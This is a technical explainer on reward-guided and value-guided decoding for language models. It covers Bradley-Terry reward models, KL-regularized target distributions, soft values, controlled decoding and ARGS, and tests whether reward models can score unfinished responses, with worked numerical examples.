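# Token-level reward-guided and value-guided decoding for language models

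## What does it mean to steer a language model with a reward while it writes?

Reward-guided decoding is a way to steer what a language model writes without retraining it. A second model, often a smaller one, scores possible continuations as the text is generated, and those scores change the probabilities of what comes next. Researchers have used the technique to keep models from producing toxic text, to keep summaries within a word limit and, since about 2023, to bring answers closer to what people say they prefer. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) classify it as "guided decoding" in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods. They use the term for procedures in which an outside criterion adjusts the model's next-word probabilities.

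### One token at a time

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. At each step, it computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary of tens of thousands, based on the prefix, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. A rule then picks a token and adds it to the prefix, and the process repeats until the rule picks a special end-of-sequence token.

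The rule for picking each token is called decoding, and we can choose it freely. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, after a temperature setting sharpens or flattens them. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to sum to one, and draws one of those tokens. Guided decoding usually uses this shortlist because running a second neural network on fifty thousand candidates at every step takes far too much computation, while running it on ten or forty may be feasible.

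### Where the reward comes from

The second model is typically a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number. Its training data are comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, noticed in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores, and that asking which response was better worked almost as well. The usual recipe for turning such choices into a scoring function is the Bradley-Terry loss. In the form that Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used for summaries of Reddit posts, it reads

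loss = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here x is the prompt, y₊ the response the person preferred, y₋ the rejected one, and r the reward model's output. Suppose the model gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model in effect predicts a 73% chance that a person will choose A. If the person does choose A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is −log 0.27, or 1.31, and training lowers A's reward and raises B's, eventually putting B's above A's.

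The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding ten to both changes nothing, and a single reward means little without another to compare it with. The formula also fixes the unit, so a gap of 1 means the odds are e to 1, or roughly 2.7 to 1, that people prefer the higher-scoring response. Rewards and log-probabilities are therefore on the same kind of scale, so adding them is less arbitrary than it looks.

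Reward models are usually used to retrain the language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to GPT-3. RLHF fine-tunes the model on demonstrations written by people, trains a reward model on people's comparisons of responses, then adjusts the language model's weights to increase the reward its responses receive. For the last step, the paper used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in the 2023 paper of that name, fine-tunes the language model directly on preference pairs, without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Best-of-N leaves the weights unchanged and instead samples N complete responses and returns the one with the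 highest reward.

### Why stay close to the base model

All of these methods pull the model away from where it started, and KL divergence is the standard measure of how far. For a single next-token choice, with p the base model's distribution and π the altered one,

KL(π ‖ p) = Σ π(z) · log( π(z) / p(z) ),

where the sum runs over the tokens z. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The value is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as π puts weight on tokens that p considers unlikely. Over a whole response the expected per-token amounts add up.

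Staying close to the base model matters because the reward model has learned much less than the base model has. Ziegler and colleagues asked people to judge only the style of a continuation and relied on a KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. Optimizing the reward without that penalty, they write, would lead to incoherent text. The reward model's scores may also be meaningless outside the limited range of responses it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of models with weaker and weaker KL penalties and had people compare the summaries with human-written references. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, quality fell while the predicted reward stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to human preference. This is called over-optimization. Smaller flaws in the reward model are easy to find. When people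 improved summaries by shortening them, human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Any method that searches hard for high reward will exploit this bias toward length.

### The basic move

Guided decoding puts the reward into the picking rule. For each candidate token, take the base model's log-probability, add λ times a score for the prefix with that token attached, and run the results through softmax again. Equivalently, multiply each probability by an exponential and rescale:

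new probability of token v ∝ p(v | prefix) · exp( λ · score(prefix + v) ).

The weight λ is the guidance strength. Under a KL penalty, the best distribution over whole responses has this same exponential form, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out.

Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, and the response so far is "First,". The shortlist is "scrub" with probability 0.50, "blot" with 0.30 and "call" (a cleaner) with 0.20. Scrubbing spreads the stain, so let the scores be −1 for "scrub", +1 for "blot" and 0 for "call". At λ = 1, the three probabilities become 0.50 × e⁻¹ = 0.184, 0.30 × e = 0.815 and 0.20 × 1 = 0.200. Dividing each by their sum, 1.199, gives the third row below.

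| λ | "scrub" | "blot" | "call" | Average score | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.004 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 1.05 |

As λ rises, each additional nat adds less to the average score. Going from 0 to 0.5 raises the score by 0.39 for 0.10 nats, while going from 1 to 3 raises it by 0.43 for 0.70 nats. A greedy rule switches abruptly from "scrub" at λ = 0.25 to "blot" at λ = 0.26, and raising λ further doesn't change its choice at this step.

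The shortlist also limits what the reward can change. If the best answer began with "sprinkle" and the base model ranked that word sixtieth, no value of λ could select it from a shortlist of forty. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) describes this dependence on the base model's candidates as a basic limitation of sampling-based methods.

### The trouble with unfinished text

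The scores in that example were made up, and getting real ones is the hard part. Reward models learn from finished responses. Stiennon and colleagues note in a footnote that theirs gives rewards only for entire summaries, never at intermediate steps. But the language model has to choose between "scrub" and "blot" at the second or third token, before the rest of the answer exists.

An answer that begins "First, scrub" could turn out good or bad. It could go on "with hot water until the stain lifts", or "nothing: blot it with a dry cloth". Suppose the base model would finish it in a way that earns a reward of −2 in three cases out of four, and +2 in the fourth. The average is −1, the score in the table. This average is called the value of the prefix, meaning the reward expected at the end under a stated way of continuing it. The value would change if something other than the base model wrote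 the endings. *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) also distinguishes reward, which depends only on the text so far, from value, which depends on the future. The plain average is only one way to summarize many endings in a single number, and when the endings differ as much as these do, the choice of average makes a large difference.

Methods differ first in how they score unfinished text. The easiest option is to give the text to a reward model built for complete responses and treat its score as meaningful, as ARGS (2024) does. Another is to train a prefix scorer on unfinished texts labelled with how they eventually turned out. A third is to look ahead by writing a provisional ending for each candidate and scoring the result. *DeAL* (Huang, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) uses lookahead because many criteria can't be judged halfway through. For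 example, nobody can tell from five words whether a response will be harmless and under ten words long.

A method must also set how much text to score at once. Scoring every token gives the finest control but requires the most accurate scorer, since two prefixes that differ in one word may have nearly equal expected rewards. A method can instead sample several short continuations, keep the one with the highest score and repeat. If each continuation is a whole response, this becomes best-of-N, where the scorer is applied only to finished text, the kind of text it was trained on.

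The strength of the guidance depends mostly on λ, but also on the shortlist size and on whether tokens are picked greedily or sampled. A λ that looks mild at one step can have a large effect over a whole response. If every token of a 128-token answer added 0.34 nats of divergence from the base model, as in the carpet example, the total would be about 44 nats. In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared methods only at totals below 10 nats, because they expected clear signs of overfitting to the reward beyond that. Real guidance stays below such a limit only because at most steps the candidates' scores hardly differ.

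### From rhyming couplets to human preferences

The idea is older than RLHF for chatbots. In *Learning to Decode for Future Success*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2017) added a weighted "value function" to each candidate's log-probability. They trained it to predict from a prefix some property of the finished sequence, such as its length or translation score, and compared it to the network that evaluates positions in the Go program AlphaGo.

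Later work mostly cites the version in *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021), which aims to generate text with a yes-or-no attribute, such as formality. *FUDGE* starts from Bayes' rule, which says that the probability of the next token given the attribute is proportional to the base probability times the probability that the finished text will have the attribute. In logarithms this is the basic move with λ = 1 and a log-probability as the score. A classifier predicts the future attribute from the prefix, and the decoder applies it to the 200 most likely tokens. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete couplets from Shakespeare's sonnets with the right metre, rhyme and sentence ending. A rule-based checker passed 44% of the guided lines, 21% of those from a fine-tuned model and none from the unguided one. The tenth syllable of one guided line had to rhyme with "fear". "Clear" would have made sense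 as the eighth syllable, but the decoder added "pretty" first, so "clear" fell on the tenth.

In 2023, methods began to use a graded reward instead of a yes-or-no attribute. Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, trained a small GPT-2 to rate text between 0 and 1 and added a multiple of that rating to the logits of the top k tokens. The same autumn, Mudgal and colleagues introduced controlled decoding, which derives the token-level rule from a reinforcement-learning objective with a KL penalty. They also introduced the version that picks among blocks of tokens. Two papers in early 2024 used the kinds of reward common in RLHF. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, used a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness directly in decoding, while Huang and colleagues treated decoding as a search that can use almost any scoring rule.

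### What people hope to gain

Retraining takes a lot of compute and fixes the objective in advance. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to fine-tune their 6.7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, and Khanov and colleagues point out that changing the reward model means running PPO again. Guided decoding leaves the model frozen, so anyone can swap the reward at run time. The reward can even be a simple rule, such as the ten-word limit Huang and colleagues used. On 176 news articles, Falcon-7B-instruct kept to the limit 16% of the time with prompting alone and 73% of the time with the same prompt plus guidance. Human raters saw no significant difference in faithfulness, relevance or coherence.

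The same scorer can also steer different models. Deng and Raffel used one small reward model to reduce toxicity in GPT-2 Large and in LLaMA models of up to 65 billion parameters. FUDGE needs only the base model's output probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so a user could in principle steer a model without access to its weights, toward an objective its developer never sees. Huang and colleagues give the example of a reward trained on confidential data.

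Most models now go through preference training, however. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes it as one stage of post-training, after instruction tuning and alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Guidance at run time therefore tends to be added to a model that is already fine-tuned. Fine-tuning doesn't increase the computation needed to run a model, but guidance does, so it has to improve the answers enough to justify the extra computation. With a shortlist of 10 and a 128-token answer, the settings Khanov and colleagues used for LLaMA-7B, the reward model has to score 1,280 candidates for each response.

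## Which next-token distribution is the right one to aim for?

The score for "First, scrub" in the carpet example was −1, because the base model would earn −2 in three endings out of four and +2 in the fourth. That average is the right score if the rest of the response is sampled without guidance. But a guided decoder keeps steering until the end, so it would usually reach the good ending. Whether the score should account for this depends on what we want from the whole response, so the derivation starts there and works back to the single token.

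### The best distribution over whole responses

Let p(y | x) be the probability that the base model answers prompt x with response y. A steered model is some other distribution q over responses. The usual objective, which RLHF shares, is a high expected reward with a charge for moving away from the base model:

E_q[ r(x, y) ] − (1/λ) · KL(q ‖ p).

A larger guidance strength λ makes divergence cheaper. Multiplying by λ and writing out the KL divergence gives

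λ E_q[r] − KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) · log( p(y | x) · exp(λ r(x, y)) / q(y) ),

where the sum runs over all responses. The product p · exp(λr) gives every response a positive weight, but the weights don't sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), turns them into a distribution:

q*(y | x) = p(y | x) · exp( λ r(x, y) ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the base model's average of exp(λr) over its responses to x. Putting Z · q* in place of the product, the objective becomes

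λ E_q[r] − KL(q ‖ p) = log Z(x) − KL(q ‖ q*).

The first term on the right doesn't depend on q. The second is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals q*, so q* is the unique response-level optimum. Any other distribution falls short of it by exactly that distribution's KL divergence from q*. *Soft Policy Optimization* (Cohen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this identity.

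### From whole responses to the next token

A language model can't draw a whole response from q* in one go. It needs the probability of the next token v after a prefix s, which is the total probability of all responses that begin with s + v, divided by the total for all responses that begin with s. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, carry out the sum. The base probability of the prefix comes out as a common factor and leaves an average of exp(λr) over the base model's continuations. The log of that average, divided by λ to return it to reward units, is the soft value of the prefix:

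S(s) = (1/λ) · log E_p[ exp(λr) | s ].

With this definition, the total probability of the responses beginning with s is p(s | x) · exp(λ S(s)) / Z(x). Dividing the total for s + v by the total for s gives

q*(v | s) = p(v | s) · exp( λ [ S(s + v) − S(s) ] ).

S(s) is the same for every candidate token, so the softmax removes it. This leaves the basic step of guided decoding, with the soft value as the score. Sampling token by token from these probabilities reproduces q* exactly, because the intermediate soft values cancel when the differences S(s + v) − S(s) are summed over a response, leaving the final reward minus the soft value of the prompt. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues derive this cancellation for any stretch of a response and call the result path consistency.

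For "First, scrub", the soft value at λ = 1 is log(0.75 · e⁻² + 0.25 · e²), or 0.67, compared with a plain average of −1. If every answer beginning "First, blot" earns 1 and every answer beginning "First, call" earns 0, the probabilities of "scrub", "blot" and "call" become 49%, 41% and 10%, compared with 15%, 68% and 17% using plain averages. With soft values, "scrub" remains the most likely because a quarter of its endings earn more than any ending after "blot".

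Yang and Klein's *FUDGE* (2021) targets this distribution for one kind of reward. If r is the log-probability that a response has the desired attribute, and λ = 1, the soft value equals the log-probability, given the prefix, that the finished response will have that attribute. Their classifier estimates this log-probability, provided its training text resembles what the base model writes.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

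The average inside the soft value covers every possible continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens left to write, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ continuations. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, write the next-token probability as a ratio of two such sums and conclude that computing it exactly is intractable. One approximation they mention is twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses in parallel and reweights them.

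The soft value can be estimated by sampling some continuations and averaging exp(λr) over them, but the estimate is poor when high rewards are rare. Suppose a prefix leads to a reward of 10 once in a thousand continuations and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is 0.01, while its soft value at λ = 1 is 3.14. About 90% of the time, a hundred samples will all miss the high reward, and the estimate will be 0. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, shows that the log of such a sampled average is too low on average, and that stronger guidance makes it more sensitive to rare high rewards. With a single sample, the estimate is that sample's reward, which on average equals the expected reward and leaves out the soft value's bonus for variation in reward.

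Some errors do no harm. Adding the same constant to every candidate's score at a prefix leaves the softmax unchanged, so a scorer can misjudge how well the response is going overall and still choose tokens correctly. Errors that differ between candidates accumulate over the response. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues bound the damage for a very crude scorer, a single fixed vector that they add to the logits at every step. Let ε be the largest distance, at any prefix, between that vector and the exact correction, after removing the harmless constant. The expected reward then falls short of the optimum's by at most

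R · ε · √(T/8),

where R is the range of the reward and T the number of tokens. Their argument applies to any scorer with that accuracy. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a 128-token answer, the possible loss is 4ε. Since ε measures the combined error over the whole vocabulary, a scorer would have to be extraordinarily accurate before this guarantee meant much. The bound describes the worst case, and real losses may be far smaller.

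### Controlled decoding's token-level target

Mudgal and colleagues avoid the exponential average by posing the problem one token at a time. Their value function is the ordinary one: V(s) is the expected reward when the base model writes the rest. For any next-token distribution π at prefix s, they define an advantage,

A(s; π) = Σ π(v | s) · V(s + v) − V(s),

which is the expected gain from choosing one token with π and then handing the pen back to the base model. The base model's own advantage is zero. The objective is the advantage times λ, minus the KL divergence for that one token:

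J(s; π) = λ · A(s; π) − KL( π(· | s) ‖ p(· | s) ).

The algebra of the previous derivation applies again, with V(s + v) in place of the reward and tokens in place of responses. It gives their Theorem 2.1, which states that the optimal policy is unique and equals

π*(v | s) = p(v | s) · exp( λ V(s + v) ) / N(s),

where N(s) is a sum over the vocabulary that makes the probabilities add up to one. Their tokenwise sampling rule is therefore the basic move again, with a trained prefix scorer's estimate of V as the score.

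V is an ordinary average, so the reward of one sampled continuation is an unbiased estimate of it, which makes training a scorer much simpler. *Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (2024) puts the same base-model average in the exponent and presents the result as a closed-form solution to KL-regularized reinforcement learning. This solves the token-level problem, but the resulting policy is not the next-token policy that the full-sequence policy implies, as Rashid and colleagues point out about controlled decoding.

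In a remark after the theorem, Mudgal and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation is "more restrictive than the sequence-level RL" behind RLHF and DPO. They still compare methods by expected reward against the KL divergence of the whole response, and note that this favours PPO and DPO, which optimize that trade-off directly.

### An example with two tokens

Suppose a response consists of a first token, A or B, followed by an ending. The base model picks A or B with probability 0.5 each. After A, the reward is always 1. After B, it is 2 or 0 with equal probability under the base model. Let λ = 1.

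Under controlled decoding, the values of the two prefixes are V(A) = 1 and V(B) = 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1. Their exponential factors are therefore equal, and the first token stays at 50–50. If the decoder samples B, the next choice finishes the response, so the value of each option is its reward. The good ending gets weight e² and the bad one e⁰, so the decoder chooses the good ending with probability 7.389 / 8.389, or 88%.

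The soft values differ, with S(A) = log e = 1 and S(B) = log( (e² + e⁰) / 2 ) = log 4.195 = 1.434. The response-level optimum therefore picks B with probability 4.195 / (4.195 + 2.718), or 61%. After B, its probabilities are the same 88–12 split as in controlled decoding, because there is no later steering to account for.

| Distribution | Chance of B | Chance of the good ending after B | Expected reward | KL from base (nats) | Reward − KL |
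|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50% | 50% | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Controlled decoding | 50% | 88% | 1.381 | 0.164 | 1.217 |
| Response-level optimum | 61% | 88% | 1.462 | 0.222 | 1.240 |

The shortfall of 0.023 is the KL divergence of the 50–50 choice from the 39–61 one, as the identity for the objective requires. Raising λ doesn't close the gap. At λ = 1.31, controlled decoding also has a KL divergence of 0.222 nats from the base model, but its expected reward is 1.432, still below 1.462. However large λ becomes, controlled decoding starts half its responses with A, so its expected reward can't exceed 1.5, while that of the response-level optimum approaches 2.

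B is the better first token because the decoder will also steer the next one. After B, the steered continuation earns an average reward of 1.762 with a KL penalty of 0.328 nats, so B's soft value is 1.434. The soft value of a prefix is the highest expected reward, minus the KL penalty, that steering can achieve from there. B's ordinary value of 1 is its expected reward if steering stops after B. Controlled decoding chooses each token optimally for a decoder that stops steering afterward, but it steers the later tokens too.

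### Where the missing probability goes

Zhang traces the mismatch to the normalizers. Multiplying the token-level probabilities along a response gives

p(y | x) · exp( λ [ r(x, y) − V(x) ] − Σ log Z_s ),

where Z_s is the base model's average of exp( λ [ V(s + v) − V(s) ] ) over the next token at each prefix s along the way. The response-level optimum has a single normalizer for the whole prompt, while here each response has its own. Z_s equals 1 when every next token has the same value, and it grows when a lot hangs on the next token.

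In the example, Z_s is 1 everywhere on the path through A. On the path through B it is 1 at the first token and (e + e⁻¹)/2 = 1.543 at the second. The probability of every response through B is therefore divided by an extra factor of 1.543, so the good response has probability 0.44 instead of the optimal 0.53. Zhang shows that the two targets agree only if these accumulated factors are the same for every response to a prompt. Autoregressive reward models also normalize at each token and have a related gap.

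*Evolutionary Guided Decoding* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) replaces the base model's value in the exponent with the expected reward under the optimal policy. It notes that earlier methods use the base model's continuations because samples from the optimal policy are unavailable. The new value accounts for future steering but omits the KL penalty for that steering. For B the expected reward under steering is 1.762, so the first-token rule would pick B 68% of the time. The resulting reward minus KL is 1.228, which is better than controlled decoding but worse than the optimum. Zhang points out that, in general, the continuation value has to include future KL penalties as well as future rewards.

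### Working backwards from the end

The soft value obeys a recursion, the soft Bellman equation:

S(s) = (1/λ) · log Σ p(v | s) · exp( λ S(s + v) ),

with S equal to the reward once the response is complete. The ordinary value obeys a simpler one, V(s) = Σ p(v | s) · V(s + v). In the example, the soft recursion gives the prompt a value of log( 0.5 · e¹ + 0.5 · e^1.434 ) = 1.240, the best reward minus KL in the table. A scorer that satisfied the recursion at every prefix and matched the reward at the end would give the exact target, without anyone having to sum over whole responses.

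The recursion assumes that the model chooses every token. An agent that calls a search engine or runs code also reads text it didn't write, and the exponential average is wrong for that text. In Zhang's minimal counterexample, the model has one forced action, and a fair coin then sets the reward to 0 or 1, so no policy can get an expected reward above 0.5. The soft value formula, applied to the whole sequence at λ = 1, gives log((1 + e) / 2) = 0.62, as though steering could bias the coin. The fix is to use the exponential average only over the model's own choices and a plain average over everything else.

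### Weak and strong guidance

How far the two targets differ depends on λ. Cohen, Zhang and colleagues describe the soft value as running between two familiar quantities: the expected reward under the base model when guidance is very weak, and the best reachable reward when it is very strong. For the prefix B:

| λ | Soft value of B | Chance of B under the response-level optimum |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.00 | 50% |
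| 0.1 | 1.05 | 50.1% |
| 1 | 1.43 | 61% |
| 3 | 1.77 | 91% |
| 10 | 1.93 | 99.99% |

Controlled decoding gives 50% in every row.

The weak end has a simple formula. The derivatives of the log-average with respect to λ are the mean and variance of the reward, as Cohen, Samanta and colleagues set out in a lemma, so for small λ

S(s) ≈ V(s) + (λ/2) · Var(r | s).

The first correction to the ordinary value is a bonus that grows with the spread of outcomes a token leaves possible. If all the candidate tokens leave about the same spread, the bonus is a constant that drops out of the softmax, and controlled decoding's rule is nearly right. The rule goes wrong when some tokens leave a much wider spread than others. Here λ is "weak" when λ times the typical spread of the rewards still reachable is well below 1. The same λ can therefore be weak near the end of an answer and strong at its beginning,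 when more is undecided.

When λ is very large, the decoder favours whichever prefix can still lead to the highest-reward response, however unlikely the base model is to write it. A softmax gives every token some probability, so in principle almost any response remains reachable. In practice, the base model's probabilities still have a large effect. If the base model would write a response one time in a million, a reward advantage of 2 makes up for that low probability only once λ reaches about 7.

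The targets differ most when the reward has no lower limit. For mathematics problems, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues use a reward of 0 for a correct answer and minus infinity for a wrong one. The response-level optimum is then the base model restricted to its correct answers, for any λ, and the exponent λS(s) is the log-probability that the base model reaches a correct answer from s. The ordinary value is minus infinity at every prefix from which the base model could still make a mistake, which is nearly every prefix, so the tokenwise rule usually cannot rank the candidate tokens.

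### Is the response-level optimum worth chasing?

The soft-value distribution is the best one for the stated objective, since no other has a higher reward minus KL. Whether a decoder should aim for it also depends on how far to trust the reward. The soft value gives the most weight to the highest-scoring continuations, which is where a flawed reward model's overestimates are concentrated. If the reward of 2 after B were a scoring mistake, the extra 11 points of probability on B would be due to that mistake. Plain averages are less sensitive to a few inflated scores, but they are still affected, because the final steps of controlled decoding also exponentiate the rewards.

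Rashid and colleagues go further and question whether a single response-level policy should be the target. They train a reward model on prefixes and put its score in the exponent. The resulting next-token distribution is proportional to a ratio of two KL-regularized optima, one for prefixes of the current length and one for prefixes a token shorter. Each length has its own optimum, and in their view none is necessarily better than the rest. The weakness of this argument is that people read finished responses, and the full-length objective scores those. The optimum for 20-token prefixes matters to a reader only through the responses it leads to.

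The experiments so far don't isolate the effect of the target. When Mudgal and colleagues rewarded PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, for longer replies, tokenwise controlled decoding achieved a better tradeoff between reward and whole-response KL than DPO. DPO aims at the response-level optimum, but fine-tuning evidently didn't reach it. With a reward for helpfulness and harmlessness, tokenwise control offered little improvement, but a noisy scorer would explain that as easily as the wrong exponent.

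## Can a reward model trained on complete responses judge an unfinished one?

Both targets in the previous section require a scorer for unfinished text. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search; Khanov et al., 2024) does this with a reward model trained on complete responses, without further training.

### How ARGS picks a token

At each step, the decoder does the following:

1. It attaches each of the base model's k most likely tokens to the prefix in turn, and the reward model scores the result as if it were a finished answer.
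2. Each candidate's total is the base model's output for that token plus w times the reward.
3. The greedy version takes the candidate with the highest total. The sampling version draws one from a softmax over the totals, with a temperature.

The weight w is the guidance strength, written with a different letter. Controlled decoding uses the value V(s + v), while ARGS uses r(s + v), the reward the text would earn if it stopped there. The two can differ greatly. For example, "First, scrub" and "First, blot" are about equally useless as complete answers to the carpet question, but "First, blot" leads to much better advice.

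### The 2024 result

Khanov and colleagues used HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which crowd workers compared pairs of replies for helpfulness and harmlessness. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred replies, then trained a reward model starting from the fine-tuned model. On held-out pairs, the reward model scored the preferred reply higher 74.58% of the time. They chose w = 1.5 and k = 10 because those settings gave the highest average reward on validation data. They capped replies at 128 tokens.

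ARGS with greedy selection raised the average reward by 19.56% over ordinary greedy decoding. GPT-4 rated the ARGS reply at least as good as the ordinary greedy one on 64.33% of 300 test prompts.

The reward figure is weak evidence of better replies, because the same reward model both guided the search and scored the results. The average would also have risen if the search had exploited a flaw in that model. The detailed results give averages of 5.732 and 6.872, a rise of 19.9%, which differs slightly from the headline number. The percentage is also hard to interpret because Bradley-Terry rewards have no fixed zero. Adding ten to every score would shrink the same improvement to 7%.

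If the reward model were right about people's preferences, the gap of 1.14 would mean they prefer the guided reply about 76% of the time, or odds of roughly 3 to 1. GPT-4 preferred the guided reply or called a tie only 64.33% of the time. Against top-k and nucleus sampling, ARGS won or tied 54.33% and 55.33% of the time. With 300 prompts, the standard error is about 3 points, so neither result is clearly different from an even split.

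### Why the scores could be arbitrary

Rashid and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect a reward model trained on complete responses to score unfinished ones correctly. Their Theorem 1 states that a reward model trained this way with the Bradley-Terry loss may assign any value to a prefix. They prove this by writing the reward of a text as a sum of contributions, one per token. Training on complete responses constrains only the total for each response. A total of 3 can be split among 100 tokens in infinitely many ways, and the loss is the same for every split.

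In their counterexample, the last token carries the entire reward and every other token contributes zero. This reward model ranks finished responses as well as any other reward model, but it gives every unfinished one a score of zero. ARGS therefore adds w × 0 to each candidate, so the reward has no effect on decoding until the last token. In the carpet example, "scrub", "blot" and "call" stay at 50%, 30% and 20% however large w is.

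Even at the last token, the guidance is of little use because it can affect only whether the response stops. The end-of-sequence token completes the response and gets the full reward, while every other candidate leaves a prefix and gets zero. Adding ten to the reward of every complete response wouldn't change the Bradley-Terry loss, but it would make the decoder stop almost as soon as the end-of-sequence token entered the shortlist.

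The theorem also allows a reward model to score the worse of two unfinished answers higher and still rank every finished answer correctly. For example, it could give "First, scrub" a score of +1 and "First, blot" a score of −1. At λ = 1, guidance would then raise the probability of "scrub" from 50% to 81%.

However, the proof treats the score of each prefix as a free variable, whereas a real reward model uses the same weights to score prefixes and complete replies. Its score for a prefix is an extrapolation from the complete replies it was trained on. The theorem shows that the loss doesn't guarantee that this extrapolation is good, so its quality in practice has to be measured.

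### Half a response

Rashid and colleagues compared a reward model's preferences with people's on 40 pairs of human-written summaries of Reddit posts. They cut ten pairs at 25% of their length, ten at 50% and ten at 75%, and left ten whole. Two people picked the more promising summary in each pair or called it a tie. Excluding ties, the reward model's preference matched theirs 50% of the time on summaries cut at 25%, 43% at 50% and 50% at 75%, compared with 80% on whole summaries.

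Ten pairs per length is a very small sample, since random guessing would match people's choices on at least eight of ten pairs about 5% of the time. People also make mistakes when they judge from a quarter of a summary, so some of the disagreement comes from their errors. But a much larger test supports the same conclusion. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) found that seven ordinary reward models picked the preferred response 48% to 60% of the time from the first half of each response, compared with 84% to 94% from the whole.

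### Two measurements that disagree

Nikulkov cut responses at the middle token, which would often be partway through a sentence. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cascade Reward Sampling for Efficient Decoding-Time Alignment*, argue that the problem is mostly where the text is cut. Their method, CARDS, scores text only where a stretch of meaning seems complete. It finds these places using the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution, which is high when many continuations are plausible. Entropy tends to be fairly low in the middle of a phrase and high at the start of a new one. For LLaMA-7B, CARDS ends a segment when the entropy reaches 3, which in nats is the entropy of an even choice among about 20 tokens.

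Li and colleagues then tested the ordinary LLaMA-7B reward model on HH-RLHF prefixes of different lengths. The model's accuracy in telling preferred replies from rejected ones came closest to its accuracy on full replies when prefixes ended at these boundaries. Fixed-length cuts did worse, as did two other ways of scoring partial text. They saw the same pattern with a Llama-2-7B reward model on another preference dataset, UltraFeedback. Prefix rewards also correlated with full-reply rewards, more strongly at segment ends than at fixed-length cuts. They call this correlation strong but give no coefficient in the text.

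Li and colleagues conclude that the reward model approximates the value function at segment ends, but one of their own findings counts against this. The value of a prefix is the average value of its possible continuations, so on text sampled from the base model the average value should be the same at every length. They report that longer prefixes get higher rewards on average, so CARDS raises its acceptance threshold as the text grows. The reward model's scores are therefore not values, though they may still be useful for ranking prefixes of equal length.

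In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion with the same LLaMA-7B reward model and the same entropy threshold of 3. They generated many responses of up to 192 tokens to one prompt from AlpacaFarm, a set of instructions for testing chat models. They scored each response in full, at exactly one third of its length, and at the last segment boundary before that point, then used linear fits to compare the partial scores with the full scores. They found a slightly higher correlation at the segment boundaries than at the exact cuts, but described both as "barely any correlation". They also plotted the reward after every token for two of the responses, and it jumped about as much at segment ends as elsewhere.

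The same paper also tracks a Llama 3 reward model's scores sentence by sentence. In an answer about estimating variance, the reward fell by 6.13 after a sentence that introduced a formula and ended in a colon, then rose by 4.12 once the answer began to define the symbols. A model that scores each prefix as a finished answer might well give a low score to one that stops at a colon. But in another answer the reward rose by 3.05 after the single word "Example:", so this doesn't explain every change.

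### What could reconcile them

Both groups used the same reward model, so it can't explain the disagreement. Segment ends can't explain much of it either, since Qiu and colleagues tested them and gained little. But the threshold may not transfer between base models. Li and colleagues used 2 instead of 3 for Mistral-7B, so a threshold of 3 could split another model's text in the wrong places.

Length probably accounts for part of the difference. Li and colleagues worked with replies of at most 128 tokens, and their plots show the relationship between partial and full rewards tightening as the prefix grows from a quarter to three quarters of the reply. One plot leaves out only the last segment, so the prefix should have nearly the same reward as the whole reply. Qiu and colleagues looked at the first third of longer responses, where more is undecided. There is related evidence from process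 reward models, which learn to grade individual steps of a solution. In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025), scores for half a step in a maths problem predicted the score for the whole step, which is only a short way ahead, with an R² of 0.63 (a correlation of about 0.79).

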